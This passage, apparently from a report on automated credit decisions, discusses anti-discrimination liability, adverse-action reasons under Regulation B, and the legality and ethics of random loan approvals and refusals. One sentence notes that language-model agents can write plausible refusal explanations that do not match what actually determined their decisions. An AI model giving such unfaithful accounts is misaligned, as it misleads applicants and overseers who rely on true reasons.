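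Arnold and colleagues describe a tension in US anti-discrimination case law. A conventional model may create liability for *disparate impact* if it gives equally risky people different scores because of their race. Their own model avoids that gap by using race explicitly, which may create liability for *disparate treatment*. They consider the legal standing of such models unclear. Coston and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require an adjustment for race in each prediction. If an auditor can find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, the lender will struggle to defend its current model as a business necessity. The law does not itself prescribe this test.

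### Giving reasons for a refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give applicants who are refused credit the right to know the specific main reasons. The lender can include them in the refusal or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the score, but the reasons it gives must be the ones that actually led to the refusal. This is a problem for language-model agents, which can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what determined their decision.

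Telling applicants why they were refused helps correct errors in their files. Someone refused for a recent bankruptcy that never happened can dispute the record and apply again. Reasons are much less useful for correcting errors in the model. Suppose a lender refuses people who have been in their jobs for less than a year because it wrongly believes they tend to default. An applicant can confirm that they are new to their job but can't prove that they would have repaid.

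Giving reasons also reveals information. An approval or refusal carries at most one bit. If a lender picks four reasons from a list of 20, there are 4,845 possible combinations, which could carry up to about 12 more bits. The real figure is lower because applicants can often guess their weak points. Whether applicants can fake an improvement matters more. Telling someone to pay down a debt does little harm if the lender checks the balance, but telling them their stated income is too low invites them to overstate it unless the lender verifies income.

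The case for giving reasons seems stronger for ordinary lending than for card payments, where thieves can keep probing the system. Honest loan applicants need the reasons to correct their files or improve their finances, and the lender can protect itself by checking the facts it relies on. Regulation B generally doesn't require reasons when a bank declines a single purchase, so the duty mostly applies where reasons help honest people more than they help thieves.

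### Random approvals and random refusals

Neither Article 15(4) nor the OCC's bulletin mentions random decisions, so the legality of such decisions depends on other rules. Giving every refused applicant the same chance of random approval doesn't take race or sex into account, which makes it easier to defend under discrimination law. If applicants with lower scores have a smaller chance, groups with lower scores will get fewer random approvals. Giving a small group a higher chance would produce better evidence about its outcomes, but it would also mean using group membership to decide who gets a loan.

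Rules on responsible lending are a more serious obstacle. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% risk of default because such loans are unprofitable. It could probably approve some applicants with a 25% risk at random, since they are still likely to repay, but it would have to exclude those with an 80% risk. A trial like Monedo's, in which two thirds of randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The lender would then never approve the applicants it considers riskiest, so it would have no direct way to discover that it was wrong about them.

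Even if a random draw selects a payment for release, an operator can't release it to someone under sanctions, and money-laundering rules may require a bank to hold or report a suspicious transfer.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions should evaluate automated decision systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes, including through experiments. On this view, a lender that never tests its refusals is also experimenting on its applicants, but it learns nothing from the results. Randomly approving some applicants who would otherwise be refused gives them a chance, and the evidence can help later applicants like them.

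The main objection is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Borrowers who default and victims of frauds that the operator lets through bear losses, while the operator and future applicants benefit from what is learned. The victims never agreed to take part. Two applicants with identical files also receive different answers, which can seem arbitrary even if both had the same chance. Limiting the losses and publicly disclosing the practice would answer much, but not all, of this objection.

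Random refusals are harder to justify. When a lender refuses someone the system would have approved, it doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. Random refusals can make a rule harder to game or show how being refused affects people's lives, but they deny loans to creditworthy applicants. In the United States, the lender would also have to tell these applicants the true reason, which is that they were refused at random.

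Random approvals can cause refusals too. If a lender has money for 700 loans and sets aside 14 to award at random, the 14 applicants just above its usual cut-off are refused loans they would otherwise have received. A lender that can raise extra money for the random loans avoids this, and chance then affects only applicants it would have refused anyway.
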